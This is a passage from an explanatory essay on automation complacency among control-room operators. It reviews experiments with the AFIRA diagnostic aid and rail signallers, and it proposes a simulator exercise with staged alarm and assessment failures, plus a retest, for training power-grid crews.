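- the operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen "out of the loop" fitted the model.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and stood by their conclusion.

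The first reply matters most for failure exposure, because an experiment in which the aid never gives wrong advice cannot show how crews check wrong advice. Failure exposure also doesn't depend on the lumberjack model, so the training could still work if the model is wrong about nuclear crews. In the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions of AFIRA.

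The general objection still applies, because an effect measured in students may be much smaller in professionals who already check well. Wickens and Onnasch's group concede that the model's application to real work remains an open question, and the same is true of failure exposure. Simulator experiments at Halden in Norway may provide new evidence. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, outlines experiments on automation that hides faults or works against other automation, and on ways to help operators cope. But the operators will work alone, so the experiments will not show how crews respond.

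### Rail signallers and their automation

Some evidence does come from experienced people doing their normal jobs. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers who supervised Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The signallers had used ARS for at least five years and could let it work, set a route before it did, or disable it on one section of track. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer noted what each signaller was doing. The signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS.

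The signallers spent an average of 48 per cent of their time only monitoring, but individuals ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. People at the same workstation differed considerably, although they dealt with almost the same traffic. Nobody left the workstation for more than three minutes at a time. Years of working with reliable automation had evidently not stopped them from monitoring it. But there was no standard for how much monitoring each workstation needed, so we can't tell whether those who monitored least were complacent.

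The signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, but the two groups had similar opinions of its competence. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical work, whereas laboratory studies have found that reliability matters most. But laboratory researchers usually vary the automation's reliability, and these signallers all supervised the same kind of system. The study therefore could not show how they would have reacted to a less reliable one.

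Comparing 19 statements across three activities takes 57 tests, of which about three should be significant by chance alone. Nine were significant, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any single difference may not be, especially as the tests covered only 19 people.

The signallers agreed that ARS performed well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. A grid trainer would want operators to know when their own automation works well and when it doesn't, so that they know when to check it. After a staged failure, the instructor should therefore explain what caused it and when it might happen again. Understanding may also have a drawback, because signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling were more likely both to find ARS easy to understand and to assume that it was right when they were unsure of its decision.

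### Night shifts

Grid operators also work at night, and in a further AutoCAMS experiment participants checked more, rather than less, when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students worked with AFIRA in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and the other from four to eight in the morning, after they had been awake for more than 20 hours. At night they opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent by day, and spent about three seconds longer on each diagnosis.

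AFIRA gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which was at night for half of the students. Seven of the 16 who saw it by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did. If the time of day had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The students seem to have made up for their tiredness with extra effort, which worsened their performance in other ways. They were slower to click on the communication icon at night. Those with the most automated version of AFIRA also had more trouble diagnosing faults by hand after the experimenters switched it off. A tired grid operator might likewise check an advisory properly but respond late to the next phone call.

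One night without sleep is a poor model of years of rotating shifts, and the students may have been especially careful because they knew they were tired. None of them had experienced AFIRA's failures in training, so the experiment does not show whether such experience helps at night. But it gives trainers a reason not to assume the night crew is the most complacent.

Of the people tested during the day, the seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5 per cent of the necessary readings. Their checking declined over the session, to 61.5 per cent for the wrong diagnosis. The other nine checked almost everything throughout. An average for the whole group would have hidden most of the decline, so a trainer should score operators individually.

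### Why ordinary work may not teach the lesson

In AutoCAMS, students learned quickly from a failure they noticed. Operators might learn the same way at work, without any special training, if they encountered failures often enough. The chance that they do not is easy to calculate if errors are independent, meaning that one wrong advisory makes the next no more likely to be wrong:

**chance of meeting no error = (share of advisories that are correct)^(number of advisories)**

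| Correct advisories | Advisories received | Operators who meet no error |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 36% |
| 98% | 149 | 5% |
| 99.5% | 100 | 61% |
| 99.5% | 598 | 5% |

Operators with a more reliable aid work longer before they learn how it fails. More than a third of operators would see 50 advisories without an error if the advice were 98 per cent correct, and about three-fifths would see 100 without one if it were 99.5 per cent correct.

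Errors in an EMS are unlikely to be independent. A line with the wrong status in the network model can spoil every assessment until someone corrects the status. Suppose that advisories come in groups of ten that share a model, and that every advisory in a group is wrong 2 per cent of the time and right otherwise. Fifty advisories then give an operator only five chances to see an error. About 90 per cent of operators (0.98⁵) would see none, and the rest would see ten or more.

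Operators must also discover an error to learn from it. If they discover only a quarter of the errors in advice that is 98 per cent correct, they will notice an error in 0.5 per cent of advisories. About 78 per cent of operators would then receive 50 advisories without noticing an error, even if the errors were independent. The Berlin results also suggest that people learn about each function separately, so an operator who has met a false assessment may still have no experience of a silent alarm failure.

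Planting errors in everyday work is one way to provide the missing experience. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes this for AI assistance, to find out whether users rely on it too heavily. In a live control room, an operator who missed a planted error could overload a real line, a danger that a simulator removes.

### A simulator exercise with two failures

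The exercise below combines methods from the Berlin experiments with failures like those of 2003. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Two operators work a two-hour shift on a training simulator, while an instructor plays the power plants, the computer staff and the neighbouring utilities. Beforehand, the instructor tells them that the system's advice is usually right, that any of its functions may fail, and that failures are more common in the exercise than in real work. The operators also handle routine switching requests and phone calls, because the 1993 experiment found no complacency when monitoring was people's only task. The shift contains 20 advisories, 18 of them correct:

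| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Four correct advisories |
| 20–38 | A quiet period in which the alarms work but nothing needs one |
| 38–55 | Five correct advisories |
| 55–73 | The alarm software stalls, and line D trips at minute 58 without an alarm |
| 73–100 | Seven correct advisories; the last is an alarm as line C goes out of service for planned work |
| 100–110 | The contingency tool gives a wrong assessment because its model still includes line C |
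| 110–120 | Two correct advisories |

In the silent alarm failure, the alarm software stalls but the raw readings keep updating. Line D carries 400 MW until minute 58, when the meters at both ends drop to zero, its breakers show as open, and the flows on nearby lines rise. An operator who checks any of these readings can notice the loss. Because there was an earlier quiet period, silence alone does not reveal the failure. If the crew has not reported the loss by minute 68, the instructor phones, posing as a neighbouring utility, and asks about line D. A crew that replies that it has no alarm has repeated FirstEnergy's mistake. At minute 73, the instructor restores the line and the alarms.

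**The wrong assessment.** A power plant's operators ask to keep its output unchanged for the next hour. The contingency tool recommends agreeing, because it calculates that line B would carry 900 MW if line A failed, which is below B's emergency limit of 1,000 MW. But the tool's model lists line C as in service, while the meters on C show zero. With C out of service, B would carry 1,020 MW, so agreeing to the request would be a commission error. A crew that notices the discrepancy can correct the model, rerun the calculation and ask the plant to reduce its output.

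The instructor can score how thoroughly an operator checks this assessment as in AutoCAMS, by the share of the necessary readings that the operator opens. There are four: the measured flows on A, B and C, and the status of C in the tool's model. An operator who opens only the three flows scores 0.75 but can't see the mistake, so the instructor should also record whether the operator opened both of the readings that contradict each other. The instructor needs a similar list of readings for each correct assessment, so that the score covers the whole shift and not only the failure.

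The alarm failure needs a different measure because the crew has no advisory to verify. If the network can safely run without line D for 20 minutes and the remedy takes 10, the crew has 10 minutes to notice the loss, so it should scan the main flows at least every 10 minutes. The instructor compares the crew's scans in both quiet periods with this standard and counts an omission error if the crew has not noticed the loss by minute 68. This measure answers more of Moray and Inagaki's objection than a simple count of clicks does, because its standard is based on how quickly the danger develops.

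Both measures depend on knowing what operators looked at, so the needed readings should be on displays that operators have to open, or operators should wear eye trackers. The log should also identify who opened each display, since one careful person can give the whole crew a good score.

Operators receive feedback immediately after the shift. First, each operator writes down any failures they noticed and what the critical readings showed, and the instructor compares the answers with the log, as the Berlin researchers did. The instructor then replays the shift, points out the first reading that contradicted the system, and explains the cause of each failure. The replay should include some correct advisories, so that operators also see their checks confirm good advice.

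A crew that discovers the first failure will be more alert for the second. If every crew got the wrong assessment second, the exercise would make wrong assessments seem easier to catch than they are. Half of the crews should therefore get the wrong assessment first, with the schedule adjusted so that line C goes out of service before that assessment.

Later exercises should use different failures. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer four classes to choose from:

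- **Basic failures**, in which a sensor, program or other component breaks down. The stalled alarm software belongs here.
- **Design-induced failures**, in which the automation works as its designers intended but in conditions they did not foresee, such as a line limit that assumes more wind than is blowing.
- **Coordination failures**, which can arise when the automation and the operator have different information. The outdated model fits this class, because the crew knows that line C is out of service but the tool does not.
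- **Systemic failures**, in which several automatic functions interfere with one another.

### How often the system should fail

The exercise above has two failures in 20 advisories, one for each function. If half the advisories are alarms and half are assessments, each function fails once in ten. That is half the rate in the 2008 training on misses, in which AFIRA missed two faults in ten.

No experiment has established the best rate, so this is a compromise. At a realistic rate of 99.5 per cent correct, a crew would wait too long for a failure, meeting on average one in 200 advisories, or one in every ten exercises. Many failures may not be necessary, though, since a single wrong diagnosis kept checking higher for two hours in the Berlin experiment.

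A high failure rate in training can also mislead operators. If the real system is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, a trainee who takes the exercise literally will expect 20 times too many errors. The instructor should therefore explain that the failures are unusually frequent. That warning may weaken the training's effect somewhat, but operators who believed the inflated rate could waste hours on needless checks or respond late to a real emergency. The Dalhousie experiment also showed that distrust learned from a very unreliable aid can last.

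To detect excessive distrust, the instructor should count how many of the 18 correct advisories the crew rejects and time how long it takes to act on the rest. A crew that catches both failures but rejects three correct alarms has not become safer overall, because in a real emergency each of those alarms might have needed an immediate response. Operators should also practise choosing what to check. They should fully check an assessment made just after a line has gone out of service, but may need only to glance at a routine advisory with little at stake.

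### A retest after three months

A test on the same day would mostly show that operators remember what has just happened. The crew should therefore return after about three months for another simulated shift, without being told that it will contain failures. The retest should again include one silent alarm failure and one wrong assessment, but on different lines and with at least one new cause. For example, a frozen meter could keep sending an old flow reading to the contingency tool. Operators who have learned to look only for an outdated line status would miss it.

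A utility would need a comparison group to find out whether experiencing the failures matters. Crews in this group would work the first shift with 20 correct advisories and then receive a precise explanation of the same two failures, including the readings that expose them. The exposed crews would receive that explanation too, as part of their feedback. If both groups did equally well three months later, the utility could use the explanation alone, which is cheaper. The utility should also record any real EMS failures during those three months, because a crew that has dealt with one at work no longer belongs in the comparison group.

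A single utility probably has too few crews to compare error rates, so several would have to pool their results and rely mainly on the verification scores. Research simulators could help. CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, describes simulation environments from the AI4REALNET project that let people work on power grids with AI assistance, and software that simulates failures and cyberattacks.

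In North America, utilities could add the exercise to the simulator training they already provide under PER-005, NERC's standard for training operations staff. They could then retest each crew at its next regular session.
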